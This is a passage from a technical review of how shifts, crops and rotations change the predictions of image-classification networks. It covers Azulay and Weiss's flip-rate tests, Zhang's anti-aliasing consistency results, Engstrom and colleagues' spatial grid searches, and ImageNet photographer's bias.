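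On this reading, the crop rates describe a mixture of shifts that average close to one pixel, so the error in the headline figures is probably small. The fractional shifts affect the interpretation a little more. After a move of 0.6 pixels, the second input is no longer a shifted copy of the first, because the resizing routine has to compute new values between the recorded pixels. If that routine doesn't blur the photograph before shrinking it, it introduces aliasing of its own, and some of the flips would then come from the resizing rather than the network. Fractional shifts arguably make the test more realistic, since real cameras produce them too, but they make it harder to attribute the flips to the network.

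A crop rate from Azulay and Weiss and a one-pixel rate from a study that follows the standard protocol measure slightly different things, even for the same network. Azulay and Weiss's crop protocol moves the window before resizing, so a one-pixel move may not equal one input pixel. The standard protocol moves the window after resizing, so every move is a whole number of input pixels. The black-frame and inpainting protocols don't have this problem because they move the image by exactly one input pixel after shrinking it.

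### Sensitivity at different depths of a network

By the stride argument, sensitivity should grow from layer to layer, because each subsampling step increases the total stride. Azulay and Weiss tested this inside single networks, which avoids comparing architectures trained by different people. They kept the pretrained weights and trained readouts, classifiers that each assign ImageNet classes using only the activations of one intermediate layer. InceptionResNetV2 has 134 layers, so a readout could use any of the first 133. They applied the one-pixel shift of the crop protocol and measured the flip rate and the mean absolute change for readouts at different depths of three networks.

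Predictions read out from early layers changed less than 5% of the time. Both this rate and the mean absolute change rose with depth.

Readouts from early layers normally classify much less accurately than the full network. A weak readout that spreads its probability over many classes gives each one a low probability, so its mean absolute change will be small even if the underlying features are unstable. The flip rate is more informative because a weak readout often has several classes close together at the top, and small disturbances should flip it easily. It seldom flips, which suggests that the early features hardly change. However, the flip rate could also be misleadingly low, because a poor readout may rely on a few broad cues, such as a green background, that a one-pixel shift does not disturb.

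Azulay and Weiss also displayed feature maps for one picture that they moved vertically. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 produced a blurred pattern whose total seemed to stay the same as the object moved, though the pattern did not just shift with it. In ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2, the late layers had sharper responses. Some maps responded to the object at one position but not at another, like the narrow detector in the example above. This agrees with the Keras flip rates, where VGG16 is the most stable network in the table, but the evidence is one picture and a selection of maps.

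Azulay and Weiss name both subsampling and the nonlinear functions between layers as causes. Their depth experiment can't separate the two, because deeper layers come after more of both. Their small CIFAR-10 network without subsampling was exactly invariant, which is better evidence that nonlinear functions don't break invariance on their own. They break it in combination with stride, by putting fine detail back into maps that an earlier layer had smoothed.

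The journal version gives the total stride of InceptionResNetV2 as 60, while the preprint gives 45. With a stride of 60, the network would be exactly invariant to only one shift in 3,600, but the discrepancy makes no difference to a one-pixel test.

### The objection that training never included framed pictures

Azulay and Weiss raise a natural criticism of their own tests. They shrank and embedded the photographs at test time, but others had trained the networks on ordinary crops. A classifier that has never received a 100-pixel photograph in a black frame can be expected to do badly on one, and its instability there might reveal little about how it treats normal pictures.

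Azulay and Weiss's answer relies on the distinction between full and partial invariance. A classifier that uses only an image's power spectrum, which records the strength of each spatial frequency but not the pattern's position, is fully invariant because it returns the same answer for any pattern and its shifted copy. It would be stable on framed pictures without training on them. A support vector machine, which bases its decision on a subset of its training examples, can become partially invariant if training includes shifted copies of the training patterns, but this invariance does not extend to different patterns. The results for framed pictures show that the networks are not fully invariant. Azulay and Weiss set out to test the assumption that they are, so unfamiliar pictures are a fair and even necessary test for their purpose.

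The answer is sound, but it means the 30% can't serve as an estimate of how networks behave in normal use. Failures on framed photographs don't refute the weaker claim that a classifier is stable on photographs like those it was trained on. The crop results are evidence against that claim, and the objection doesn't apply to them. The crops show objects at familiar sizes in real surroundings, and the choice of window follows a training recipe, yet every network in the table still changes its prediction on at least 5% of images.

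The four protocols don't show how much of the increase in sensitivity for framed pictures is due to the object's size. The black frame changes both the object's size and its surroundings, and inpainting only replaces the frame with smoother surroundings. Azulay and Weiss attributed the increase to the pictures being unlike the training set, and tested this separately by varying the embedded size and sorting unframed crops according to how typical they were.

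## Zhang's consistency tests on standard and anti-aliased networks

Zhang tested nine ImageNet networks as they came from the software packages, as Azulay and Weiss had done, and also tested a second version of each that blurs its feature maps before subsampling them. If aliasing makes predictions sensitive to shifts, the blurred versions should change their predictions less often when the image shifts. All nine did, but the blur removed at most about a fifth of these changes.

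### Two random windows from each photograph

Zhang downloaded the standard networks pretrained. For each validation photograph, he cut out two 224 by 224 windows at random positions and recorded whether the network's top-1 prediction was the same for both. He chose crops over circular shifts for ImageNet because they are closer to how people normally train and test these networks.

Zhang's paper defines consistency as an average over random shifts but gives no range for them on ImageNet. The code's documentation, *Training & Evaluating on Antialiased models on Imagenet*, describes the measure as how often a network classifies two random 224 by 224 crops the same. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022), which follows Zhang's setting to compare results, gives the range as 0 to 32 pixels in each direction, which covers every position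 of the crop in a 256-pixel image.

With this range, the two windows are 11 pixels apart on average, both horizontally and vertically. Fewer than 1% of pairs are within one pixel of each other in both directions, so a consistency of 89% doesn't mean that a one-pixel shift flips 11% of predictions. The windows also differ in content, since two windows 11 pixels apart in both directions share only about 90% of their area.

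### Consistency with and without a blur

Zhang's anti-aliasing filter replaces each value in a feature map with a weighted average of its neighbours. In max pooling, he blurs after taking the maximum and before subsampling. For a strided convolution, he runs the convolution with stride 1, applies the ReLU, and then blurs and subsamples. His strongest ImageNet filter has weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, divided by 16, in each direction. A weaker one has weights 1, 2 and 1, divided by 4. In the earlier example with the signal 0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1, the weaker filter changes the subsampled output to 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75 throughout after it. Both outputs average 0.75, whereas the averages without the blur were 0.5 and 1. Because the filter mainly weakens the fine detail that causes aliasing, the drop in disagreements after retraining gives a rough estimate of how many came from aliasing.

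The table gives Zhang's results for eight of the networks. The last column shows what share of the disagreements between the two windows the five-weight filter removed. MobileNetV2 is a small network designed for mobile phones.

| Network | Accuracy | Consistency | Accuracy with blur | Consistency with blur | Disagreements removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% | 78.2% | 56.6% | 82.5% | 20% |
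| VGG16 | 71.6% | 88.5% | 72.3% | 90.2% | 15% |
| ResNet18 | 69.7% | 85.1% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 21% |
| ResNet34 | 73.3% | 87.6% | 74.2% | 89.5% | 16% |
| ResNet50 | 76.2% | 89.2% | 77.0% | 91.3% | 20% |
| ResNet101 | 77.4% | 89.8% | 77.9% | 91.7% | 19% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 88.8% | 75.0% | 90.4% | 14% |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9% | 86.5% | 72.5% | 87.8% | 10% |

Accuracy did not fall in any of these networks, which surprised Zhang because a blur discards information. The result also rules out the possibility that the blurred networks became more stable only by losing the detail they need to tell classes apart.

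Zhang compared adding the filter with making the network deeper, which is the more usual way to improve it. Going from ResNet50 to ResNet101 doubles the number of layers and raises consistency by 0.6 points, while adding the five-weight filter to ResNet50 raises it by 2.1 points. The filter's advantage is smaller on ResNet18, where adding it raises consistency by 3.1 points and going to ResNet34 raises it by 2.5 points.

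Deeper networks are also more accurate, and accuracy itself brings some consistency, since a network that labelled every crop correctly would give all crops of an image the same label. Dividing the disagreement rate by the error rate partly separates the two effects. The ratio is 0.45 for both ResNet50 and ResNet101, so the extra layers improved consistency no more than their extra accuracy would suggest. With the filter, the ratio for ResNet50 drops to 0.38. Accuracy also can't explain why VGG16 is 2 points more consistent than MobileNetV2, as the two networks are almost equally accurate.

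Some of the smaller differences may come from variation between training runs, since Zhang retrained the blurred networks himself. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling* reports a consistency of 90.6% for a standard ResNet101, where Zhang measured 89.8%. With the higher figure, going from ResNet50 to ResNet101 gains 1.4 points instead of 0.6, which is still less than the filter gains. The filter improved consistency in all nine networks, so the overall result is unlikely to be due to chance.

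### Why most of the disagreements remain

Aliasing may cause more than the fifth of the sensitivity that the table suggests, because Zhang did not blur at every subsampling step. The first convolution in ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNetV2 has a stride of 2, and he left it unchanged because running it with stride 1 on the full-size picture would take a lot of computation. AlexNet's first convolution has a stride of 4, and he applied the filter to only part of that reduction.

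The changing content of the crops probably matters more. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling* tests a method that makes subsampling shift with the image. Subsampling a one-dimensional map by 2 can keep either the even or the odd positions. A small network scores both sets, and the method keeps the one with the higher score. When the map moves by one position, the two sets swap places along with their scores, so the method keeps the same values. In the example signal, a rule that kept the set with the larger sum would choose 1,1,1,1 both before and after the shift.

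On ImageNet with circular shifts, a standard ResNet18 had a consistency of 80.4%. A two-weight blur raised it to 84.4%, and the selection method, which is exactly invariant when pixels wrap around at the edges, raised it to 100%. On ordinary crops, however, a ResNet50 with both the selection method and a three-weight blur reached only 91.4%, compared with 90.9% for the blur alone. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling* attributes the remaining disagreements to padding and to the changed content at the border. If so, most of the disagreements that remain with Zhang's filter may come from the edges of the picture, and we can't tell from his crop test how much aliasing is left.

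A network can also score 100% on circular shifts and still have aliasing. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tested a small vision transformer, a network that divides the picture into patches and uses attention to exchange information between them. The standard version was 83.7% consistent under whole-pixel circular shifts and 82.0% under half-pixel shifts. A version with a similar rule for selecting positions reached 100% for whole pixels but only 87.5% for half pixels, because after a half-pixel shift neither set of positions contains the old values, so there is no right set to select. A version designed to avoid aliasing reached 99.2% and 98.7%, with almost the same accuracy as the standard one.

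### Maps of the loss inside a network

In his layer-by-layer test of a 13-layer VGG on CIFAR-10, Zhang also measured how far the features deviate from exact shift-equivariance. For each layer, he mapped the cosine distance between the shifted features of the original image and the features of the shifted image, with one coloured point for each of the 1,024 circular shifts.

Blue stands for zero distance, and red stands for half the average distance Zhang measured between the features of two different pictures. A red point therefore means that moving a picture changes its features about half as much as replacing it with another picture.

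The maps are blue everywhere up to the first subsampling. After it, the exact shifts form a regular pattern of dots, and the spacing between the dots doubles with each further subsampling. Of the 1,024 shifts, 256 remain exact after the first subsampling, then 64, 16, 4, and finally only the zero shift.

The five-weight filter leaves the number of exact shifts unchanged, since the stride stays the same, but it reduces the distance for the other shifts and removes the sharp losses at the subsampling layers. Zhang also found that the convolution filters became smoother when he trained the network with the blur.

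He then let training adjust the blur weights, starting from the fixed values. Accuracy held steady, but consistency on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.0% to 97.5% for the three-weight filter and from 98.4% to 97.3% for the five-weight one. Zhang notes that training contains no explicit incentive to learn shift invariance.

Accuracy can follow the same periodic pattern. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, trained a simple network with global average pooling on MNIST handwritten digits and tested it on shifted digits. Accuracy peaked when the shift was a multiple of the pooling size and fell in between. With a pooling size of 2, the peaks came at 2, 4 and 6 pixels, and the pattern changed accordingly for sizes 3 and 4.

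Alabau-Bosque and colleagues also modified VGG16 by adding global average pooling after each max-pooling layer and feeding the results directly to the classifier. On digits at a resolution of 128 by 128, this variant lost at most about 4 points of accuracy, while the unmodified network lost nearly all its accuracy at some positions. The remaining losses formed vertical bands, so they depended on the horizontal shift. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues attribute the bands to pooling, but square pooling windows should produce bands in both directions. The bands may be vertical because the long strokes of digits are often close to vertical, which puts more fine detail in the horizontal direction, but they did not test this.

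They shifted 10,000 ImageNet photographs from 160 classes by up to 50 pixels in each direction and filled the gaps with copies of the same picture. Compared with centred pictures, the unmodified VGG16 lost 9 points of accuracy on average, and the variant lost 5. They mainly blame VGG16's fully connected layers, which treat each position of the last feature map as a separate input. A blur before subsampling can't remove that dependence on position, which may be another reason the filter failed to remove most of VGG16's disagreements in Zhang's test.

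### One-pixel steps with the filter

Zhang tested ResNet50 on one-pixel shifts, using the translation sequences of ImageNet-P. The standard network's prediction changed on 4.86% of the steps. With anti-aliasing filters of two, three and five weights, the rate fell to 4.42%, 3.95% and 3.78%. Over 30 steps, that is about 1.5 changes per photograph for the standard network and 1.1 with the five-weight filter.

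The 4.86% is close to the 6.1% that Azulay and Weiss measured for the PyTorch ResNet50 on crops. Their shifts were diagonal and their windows varied in size, so we shouldn't expect the same number.

The strongest filter reduced the flip rate for translation by 22%, more than for any of the other nine kinds of change in the benchmark. The next largest reductions, about 17% each, were for rotation and scaling, which also move the picture's content. For changes in brightness, which move nothing, the flip rate rose by 4%. The aliasing explanation predicts this ordering, although the filter also reduced flips under noise by about 12%, probably because blurring averages out noise.

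Azulay and Weiss ran their own tests on three of Zhang's networks with the five-weight filter and concluded that anti-aliasing is only a partial solution. With shrunken photographs in a black frame, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the predictions. On crops of photographs that were unlike the training images, the rate reached 20%.

Zhang's results and those of Azulay and Weiss agree better than their conclusions suggest, since Zhang emphasised the improvement and Azulay and Weiss emphasised the flips that remained. Without the filter, the PyTorch networks flipped on 18% to 20% of the framed photographs, so the filter removed between a sixth and a quarter of the flips. That is close to the shares in Zhang's crop test and on ImageNet-P. The framed photographs are the stronger evidence against the filter, because a photograph that moves inside a black frame keeps all its pixels,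 so missing content can't explain the flips.

Azulay and Weiss's explanation is that nonlinear functions applied after a blur can reintroduce aliasing. In their example, a blurred and subsampled map is 0,4,4,0 before a shift and 1,6,1,0 after it. Both sum to 8, but a unit that responds only to values above 5 responds only after the shift. Michaeli and colleagues likewise note that earlier designs for reducing aliasing did not eliminate it completely and so could not guarantee shift invariance.

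### A network without subsampling

The surest way to prevent aliasing is not to subsample. Zhang estimates that evaluating the later layers of VGG densely would multiply their computation by 4, 16, 64 and 256, whereas his largest filter makes a forward pass take about 12% longer.

The cleanest test of what causes the sensitivity is Azulay and Weiss's comparison of two small CIFAR-10 networks, one with subsampling and one without. When a shrunken picture was shifted by one pixel inside a black frame, the network with subsampling was sensitive to the shift and the other was exactly invariant. Shifting a crop changes the content of the picture, so even the output of the network without subsampling could change.

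Neither network had trained on pictures of these sizes, so unfamiliar sizes were not enough to cause the sensitivity without subsampling. The result doesn't show that subsampling is enough on its own, because how often a network with stride changes its prediction also depends on how much fine detail its feature maps contain for a given picture.

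## Searching for the shift that does most damage

In the one-pixel tests and Zhang's crop test, the experimenters chose each shift without regard to its effect. In a search, experimenters try many shifts of the same image and keep the one that does the most damage. An image's worst result can't be better than its average result, so accuracy under a full search can't be higher than accuracy under random shifts from the same set.

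A search that skips positions may miss the most damaging shift. The accuracy it gives is therefore only an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, and can make a network look more robust than it is.

### Gradient, grid and random draws

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, compared three ways of searching. They posted the paper in 2017 and published it in 2019. Their attacks combined a translation with a rotation about the centre of the picture. A pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

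u′ = u·cos θ − v·sin θ + δu, v′ = u·sin θ + v·cos θ + δv,

and an interpolation routine fills in values where pixels land between grid points. The attacker wants the δu, δv and θ that give the highest loss on the correct label.

To keep the transformed image similar to the original, Engstrom and colleagues limited rotations to 30 degrees either way and each translation to roughly 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet. They tested a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

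The gradient search starts from a random move and takes 200 small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The grid search tries every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, which makes 775 moves per image. The worst-of-k search draws k = 10 random moves and keeps the worst. Only the gradient search needs access to the network's internals.

The table gives the share of images that the standard networks classified correctly.

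| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmoved picture | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| Translation only, one random draw | 98.6% | 88.5% | 73.2% |
| Translation only, grid search | 89.8% | 66.2% | 60.4% |
| Translation and rotation, one random draw | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Translation and rotation, gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Translation and rotation, worst of 10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
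| Translation and rotation, grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

The gradient search started from a random move and took 200 steps. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it did about as much damage as a single random move.

Engstrom and colleagues explained this by plotting the loss of a few images against translation and rotation. The plots had many separate peaks, most of them low, and a gradient search climbs the nearest one and stays there. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient can't be used to choose a direction. Gradient searches work much better for attacks that alter each pixel separately, because the peaks they reach there tend to be about equally high. A grid search would be impractical for those attacks because they have thousands of values to vary, while translation and rotation together have only three.

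Ten random draws did so well because a significant fraction of images failed at 20% or more of the grid points, although most images had only a few damaging moves. If an image fails at 20% of all moves, ten random draws have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finding at least one failure.

### Translation without rotation

The lowest accuracies, 2.8% on CIFAR-10 and 31.4% on ImageNet, required rotation as well as translation. With translation alone, the grid search left 66.2% and 60.4% of the images correct. On ImageNet, a random translation lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points and the search lowered it by 15.5. The network therefore failed on one in five of the photographs it had classified correctly when unmoved, in at least one position on the grid.

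The true worst case is probably lower still, because the grid is coarse. It tests shifts of −24, −12, 0, 12 and 24 pixels along each axis, which covers 25 of the 2,401 whole-pixel positions in the allowed range. The spacing also hides failures caused by aliasing in ResNet-50's first two subsampling steps, each of which halves the resolution. Zhang's layer-by-layer test showed that a shift by a multiple of 4 pixels passes through both steps without aliasing, and every shift on the ImageNet grid is a multiple of 4. The 60.4% also doesn't measure sensitivity to one-pixel shifts, because the smallest move tested is 12 pixels.

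On CIFAR-10 the same spacing gives shifts of 1.5 and 3 pixels. A shift of 1.5 pixels requires averaging neighbouring pixels, which blurs the image slightly and may cause some of the failures at that shift.

### Black borders and lost pixels

When an image shifts inside a fixed frame, it loses pixels on one side and leaves an empty strip on the other. Engstrom and colleagues filled the strip with black. To check whether the lost pixels caused the failures, they also padded the images with black so that nothing could leave the frame, and trained new networks on the padded images.

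They concluded that cropping was not the cause. The results for translation with rotation support this, since the grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. The results for translation alone are less clear. With padding, accuracy under the worst translation rose from 66.2% to 83.4% on CIFAR-10, so lost content may explain much of the original drop there. On ImageNet, it fell from 60.4% to 28.0%.

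The ImageNet result resembles the higher flip rates that Azulay and Weiss found for photographs in a black frame. Unfamiliar borders are a less likely explanation here, because these networks had trained on padded pictures, while Azulay and Weiss's had never trained on framed ones. The comparison also involves different trained networks, so it can't isolate the effect of the border.

On CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues also tried filling the strip with a mirror image of the picture. This made little difference to the standard network, which got 5.4% correct under the full grid search with mirrored strips and 8.1% with black ones. The main experiment gave 2.8% for black strips with nominally the same setup, so differences of a few points mean little here. The filling mattered more after training on moved pictures. A network trained with black strips scored 59.9% under the grid search with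 black strips but only 40.6% with mirrored ones. A network trained with mirrored strips scored 54.0% with mirrored strips and 41.5% with black ones. Both networks had learned to tolerate the moves partly by getting used to one kind of strip. Alternating between the two fillings in training nearly matched the better score for each kind of strip.

### Training against the search

Standard training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet already includes random crops. Engstrom and colleagues compared it with training without crops and with training on random translations and rotations drawn from the attack range. Drawing them from a slightly wider range gave similar results.

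Worst-of-10 training draws ten random moves each time an image comes up, computes the loss for all ten, and trains only on the one with the highest loss. This made training take roughly six times as long. A full grid search at every step would have required hundreds of times as much computation.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unmoved | CIFAR-10, worst translation | CIFAR-10, worst translation and rotation | ImageNet, unmoved | ImageNet, worst translation | ImageNet, worst translation and rotation |
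|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 66.2% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 60.4% | 31.4% |
| No random crops | 90.3% | 46.1% | 1.9% | 70.8% | 45.2% | 16.5% |
| Random moves | 90.0% | 79.0% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 45.7% | 32.9% |
| Worst of 10 | 91.3% | 83.0% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 61.2% | 52.8% |

On CIFAR-10, random moves and worst-of-10 training both helped a great deal, and worst-of-10 training helped more. On ImageNet, random moves raised accuracy under the combined search by only 1.5 points and lowered accuracy on unmoved pictures by 10 points. Worst-of-10 training raised accuracy under the combined search from 31.4% to 52.8% without lowering accuracy on unmoved pictures.

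Almost none of that improvement was under translation. Accuracy under the worst translation rose from 60.4% to 61.2%, while accuracy under the worst rotation rose from 45.0% to 61.1%. This is probably because random crops had already exposed the standard network to translated objects, but nothing in its training had exposed it to rotated ones. The crops raise accuracy under the worst translation by about 15 points on ImageNet and 20 on CIFAR-10. It's harder to say why training on random moves lowered the ImageNet network's accuracy under translation alone so much, to 45.7%, when worst-of-10 training drew from the same range of moves and did no harm.

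Engstrom and colleagues also tried voting at test time. They classified several randomly moved copies of the input and returned the most frequent label. With worst-of-10 training on ImageNet, voting raised accuracy under the combined search from 52.8% to about 56% and lowered accuracy on unmoved pictures from 76.1% to 74.9%.

Training a network to withstand small adversarial changes to its pixels did not make it robust to translations. On MNIST, such a network had 34.1% accuracy under the worst translation, compared with 89.8% for a standard network. On CIFAR-10, the two kinds of network lost a similar share of their correct answers.

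### Every position within two pixels

Zhang ran a complete search on a smaller problem, the 13-layer VGG on CIFAR-10 with circular shifts. The network had to be right at every allowed position. Allowing shifts of up to 2 pixels in each direction gives 25 positions, and allowing up to 16 covers all 1,024, since shifts of −16 and +16 coincide on a 32-pixel-wide image that wraps around.

Zhang's accuracy over 25 positions can't be compared directly with the accuracy Engstrom and colleagues report over their own grid of 25 translations. Zhang uses whole-pixel shifts of at most 2 pixels with no lost content, while Engstrom and colleagues use shifts of up to 3 pixels that include half-pixel steps and bring in black strips.

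The standard network was very sensitive to an adversary that searched for the most damaging shift. Longer blur filters made it more robust, with or without shifted copies in training. A network with a seven-weight filter trained without shifted copies was more robust to this search than a standard network trained with them. The ranking reversed on randomly shifted images, where the standard network trained with shifted copies was 93.8% accurate and the blurred network trained without them was 93.0% accurate. The standard network was right slightly more often on average, but its errors were spread over more images, so more images had at least one shift that caused an error.

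### How one model can score 84% and 51%

XCiT-Nano, the small vision transformer in *Alias-Free ViT* that was 83.7% consistent under whole-pixel circular shifts, classifies 70.4% of the ImageNet validation images correctly. Its accuracy drops to 50.9% when an adversary may choose any whole-pixel circular shift of up to 6 pixels in each direction.

Part of the gap arises because consistency also counts wrong predictions that stay the same when the image shifts. A perfectly invariant network with XCiT-Nano's accuracy would score 70.4% under the search, so sensitivity to shifts accounts for the remaining 19.5 points of the gap.

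The rest of the gap arises because the adversary can choose from 169 positions, including the original, while the random test draws only one. The 50.9% of images that are correct at every position never change their prediction within that range. If the random shifts come from the same range, all the changes must come from the other 49.1%, whose predictions change at about a third of the shifts on average (16.3/49.1). The prediction for such an image will probably stay the same under one random shift but is unlikely to stay the same under all 168.

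Sensitivity is unevenly distributed across images. About half of all images are classified correctly at every position, whereas practically none would be if every image had the same independent 16.3% chance of its predicted class changing at each shift.

A larger version, XCiT-Small, has 82.0% accuracy, 91.4% consistency and 70.9% accuracy under the search. It loses about 14% of its correct answers under the search, compared with 28% for the smaller network. The search barely affects networks designed to be invariant. Accuracy falls from 70.5% to 69.9% for the alias-free version of XCiT-Nano. It stays at 68.4% for the version that selects its sampling positions to follow the shift, because that network's output is identical at all 169 positions.

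Circular shifts leave a seam in most photographs, so *Alias-Free ViT* also includes searches over crop shifts of up to 6 pixels and shifts by fractions of a pixel. The alias-free version of XCiT-Small was the most robust in both searches. Among the networks compared with it, a standard vision transformer with 86 million parameters lost the most accuracy under crop shifts but was more robust to fractional shifts than several networks that combine convolution with attention.

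### Moving a rendered object

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) searched over the position of an object in a three-dimensional scene. They rendered 30 objects, such as a school bus and a traffic light, against a plain background and classified the pictures with Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. For each object they took 100 poses that the network had classified correctly. They then changed only one coordinate, trying 100 random values, and recorded the smallest change that produced a wrong label.

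The median smallest shift that changed the label was 2 pixels horizontally and 4.5 pixels vertically, taking the median over poses and then over objects. A typical 2-pixel move need not change the label. Across all the random positions, including distant ones, the median failure rate was 42% for horizontal moves and 49% for vertical ones.

The starting poses were also unusual. Alcorn and colleagues had found them by placing objects at random angles and distances. The network classified a typical object correctly in only about 3% of these poses, so the poses around a correctly classified one may well be misclassified. Moving an object sideways in three dimensions also changes the perspective slightly, so the new picture is not an exact shifted copy of the old one.

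The smallest change that causes a failure may actually be below 2 pixels. Inception-v3 usually takes images 299 pixels wide. If the rendered pictures were that size, 100 random positions across the frame would lie about 3 pixels apart, and the nearest would typically be 1 or 2 pixels from the start. The search would therefore rarely have detected a failure at a much smaller distance.

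## Photographer's bias and the test of typical and atypical images

The ImageNet networks that Azulay and Weiss tested had been trained on random crops, so they had routinely seen one-pixel shifts. Azulay and Weiss explain the networks' continued sensitivity to these shifts by photographer's bias, the regularity in a dataset that results because photographers usually put the object near the middle and let it fill much of the frame. They argue that a network trained on such pictures learns to ignore small shifts only in pictures framed the same way.

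### The argument

It has three premises:

1. The ImageNet photographs of a class show the object in a narrow range of positions and sizes.
2. Training lowers the loss on the training photographs and their crops, and a network can bring that loss to zero by being invariant only for pictures of this kind.
3. What a network learns in training carries over to new pictures only as far as they resemble the training pictures.

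If all three hold, invariance should fail for pictures that show objects at unusual positions or sizes.

The argument is weakest in its premise about the loss, which is only about what can happen. A network could also fit the training set with filters that respond mainly to coarse detail. Its feature maps would then be smooth enough for their stride, and it would be invariant for every picture. Azulay and Weiss write that one would expect training on random crops to produce such filters. The premises don't rule this out, so they explain why training might leave a network only partially invariant, but measurements are needed to establish that it did.

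### How narrow the framing is

For the 2018 preprint, Azulay and Weiss hand-labelled the training images of five categories: Tibetan terrier, elephant, pineapple, bagel and rowing paddle. In the terrier pictures they marked the dog's eyes, using the midpoint between them as the position of the face and the distance between them as its size. Neither position nor size was close to uniformly distributed, and almost all the pictures were centred close-ups of the face. The other four categories gave similar results.

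To cover all 1,000 categories, they used the bounding boxes that ImageNet provides for many of its pictures. They took each box's centre as the object's position and its height as the object's size, then used a chi-squared test to check whether position and size were uniformly distributed in each category. In more than 900 categories, the test rejected uniformity for both, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰.

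A p-value that small shows that the framing is not uniform, but not how far from uniform it is. Suppose a category has 1,000 boxes, sorted by position into ten bins that would each hold 100 if the framing were uniform. If five bins hold 126 boxes each and the other five hold 74 each, the chi-squared statistic is 67.6 and the p-value is below 10⁻¹⁰. A network trained on this category would still get plenty of examples from every bin. With only 100 boxes, the p-value would stay above 10⁻¹⁰ even if five bins held 18 boxes each and the other five held 2 each.

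Uniformity is also a doubtful standard for position, because a large object's box must be near the centre of the picture to fit inside it. A box that covers half of a picture's area and has the same proportions as the picture is 71% as wide and 71% as high, so its centre must lie in the middle 29% of the width and height, wherever the photographer pointed the camera.

Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, measure the bias with two scores. The size score for a class is the average share of the picture that the object's bounding box covers. The centre score is one minus the distance between the centres of the object and the picture, where the distance is the larger of the horizontal and vertical offsets. In the validation set, objects fill about half of the picture on average, most classes are highly centred, and objects rarely appear in the corners. The class "toyshop" scores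 highest on both measures, "volleyball" is the least centred, and "balance beam" has the smallest objects.

The centre score has the same problem as the test for uniformity. If offsets are fractions of the picture's width and height, randomly placed objects would score 0.67 on average when they are tiny and about 0.90 when their boxes cover half the picture. A high centre score is therefore weak evidence of a preference for the middle that is separate from the preference for large objects.

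An older statistic supports the premise about framing. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) defines "chance performance of localization" as the accuracy of a detector that takes the box of one random object in a class and proposes the same box for every other picture. The statistic is high when the boxes of a class are alike in place and size, and it correlates at 0.9 with average object size. The 20 categories of PASCAL VOC, an object detection benchmark, average 8.7%. The 562 most difficult ImageNet categories have the same average, so the boxes in the other 438 are more regular than is typical in PASCAL. The premise holds for ImageNet as a whole, but much more strongly for some classes than for others.

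Researchers had studied biases of this kind for years. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, compared popular recognition datasets on several criteria, including how well a recogniser trained on one dataset generalises to another. They complained that some collections had become "closed worlds unto themselves". *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) uses the term "capture bias" for dataset bias that comes from the camera and from the collector's preferences for viewpoint and lighting. Photographer's bias is a form of capture bias.

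The bias is hard to notice on a standard test because the test pictures share it. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) reports a strong centre bias even in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, two collections meant to test recognition on unusual pictures. Zooming in on the centre raised the accuracy of every ImageNet-trained network in that study. In the 2018 preprint, Azulay and Weiss removed the bias from test photographs by shrinking them to half their size and placing them at random locations in a larger, inpainted picture. Their networks' accuracy fell below 50%, although people recognised the objects as well as before.

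### Shrinking the embedded picture

If networks are stable only for familiar framing, their predictions should flip more often as the framing becomes less familiar. Azulay and Weiss tested this by varying the size of the photograph inside the frame, from close to the network's input size (224 pixels for VGG16 and ResNet50, 299 for InceptionResNetV2) down to about 100 pixels. At about 220 pixels, a one-pixel shift or rescaling changed the top-1 prediction about 10% of the time. At about 100 pixels, it did so about 30% of the time for the more modern networks.

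The trend is in the predicted direction, but shrinking a picture, besides making it unfamiliar, reduces the number of positions it covers in the last feature map. ResNet50 has a total stride of 32, so a picture 224 pixels wide covers 49 positions, while one 100 pixels wide covers about 10. Global pooling averages over these positions, and some of the aliasing errors cancel in the average. If the errors were independent, they would be about 2.2 times as large (√(49/10)) relative to the object's signal for the small picture. A small picture could thus be less stable than a large one even in a network trained on small pictures. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on shrunken and framed pictures did become more stable on them, which suggests that unfamiliarity is at least part of the cause.

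Some of the flips may also occur because the networks are less confident on shrunken photographs. The typicality experiment avoids both problems because it leaves the photographs at their normal size.

### How the typicality experiment works

Azulay and Weiss drew 1,000 random validation photographs and scored each for typicality, meaning how closely it resembles its nearest neighbours in the training set. They cropped the centre of the photograph, ran it through ResNet50 and took the output of the global average pooling layer, a list of 2,048 numbers. Write φ(x) for this list. They compared it with the list for every image in the training set, using the normalized correlation

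s(x, t) = φ(x)·φ(t) / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖φ(t)‖),

which is 1 when the two lists are proportional. (Some definitions first subtract the mean from each list.) The typicality of x is the average of s over the ten training images with the highest values:

typicality(x) = (1/10) · Σ s(x, t_j), with j running from 1 to 10.

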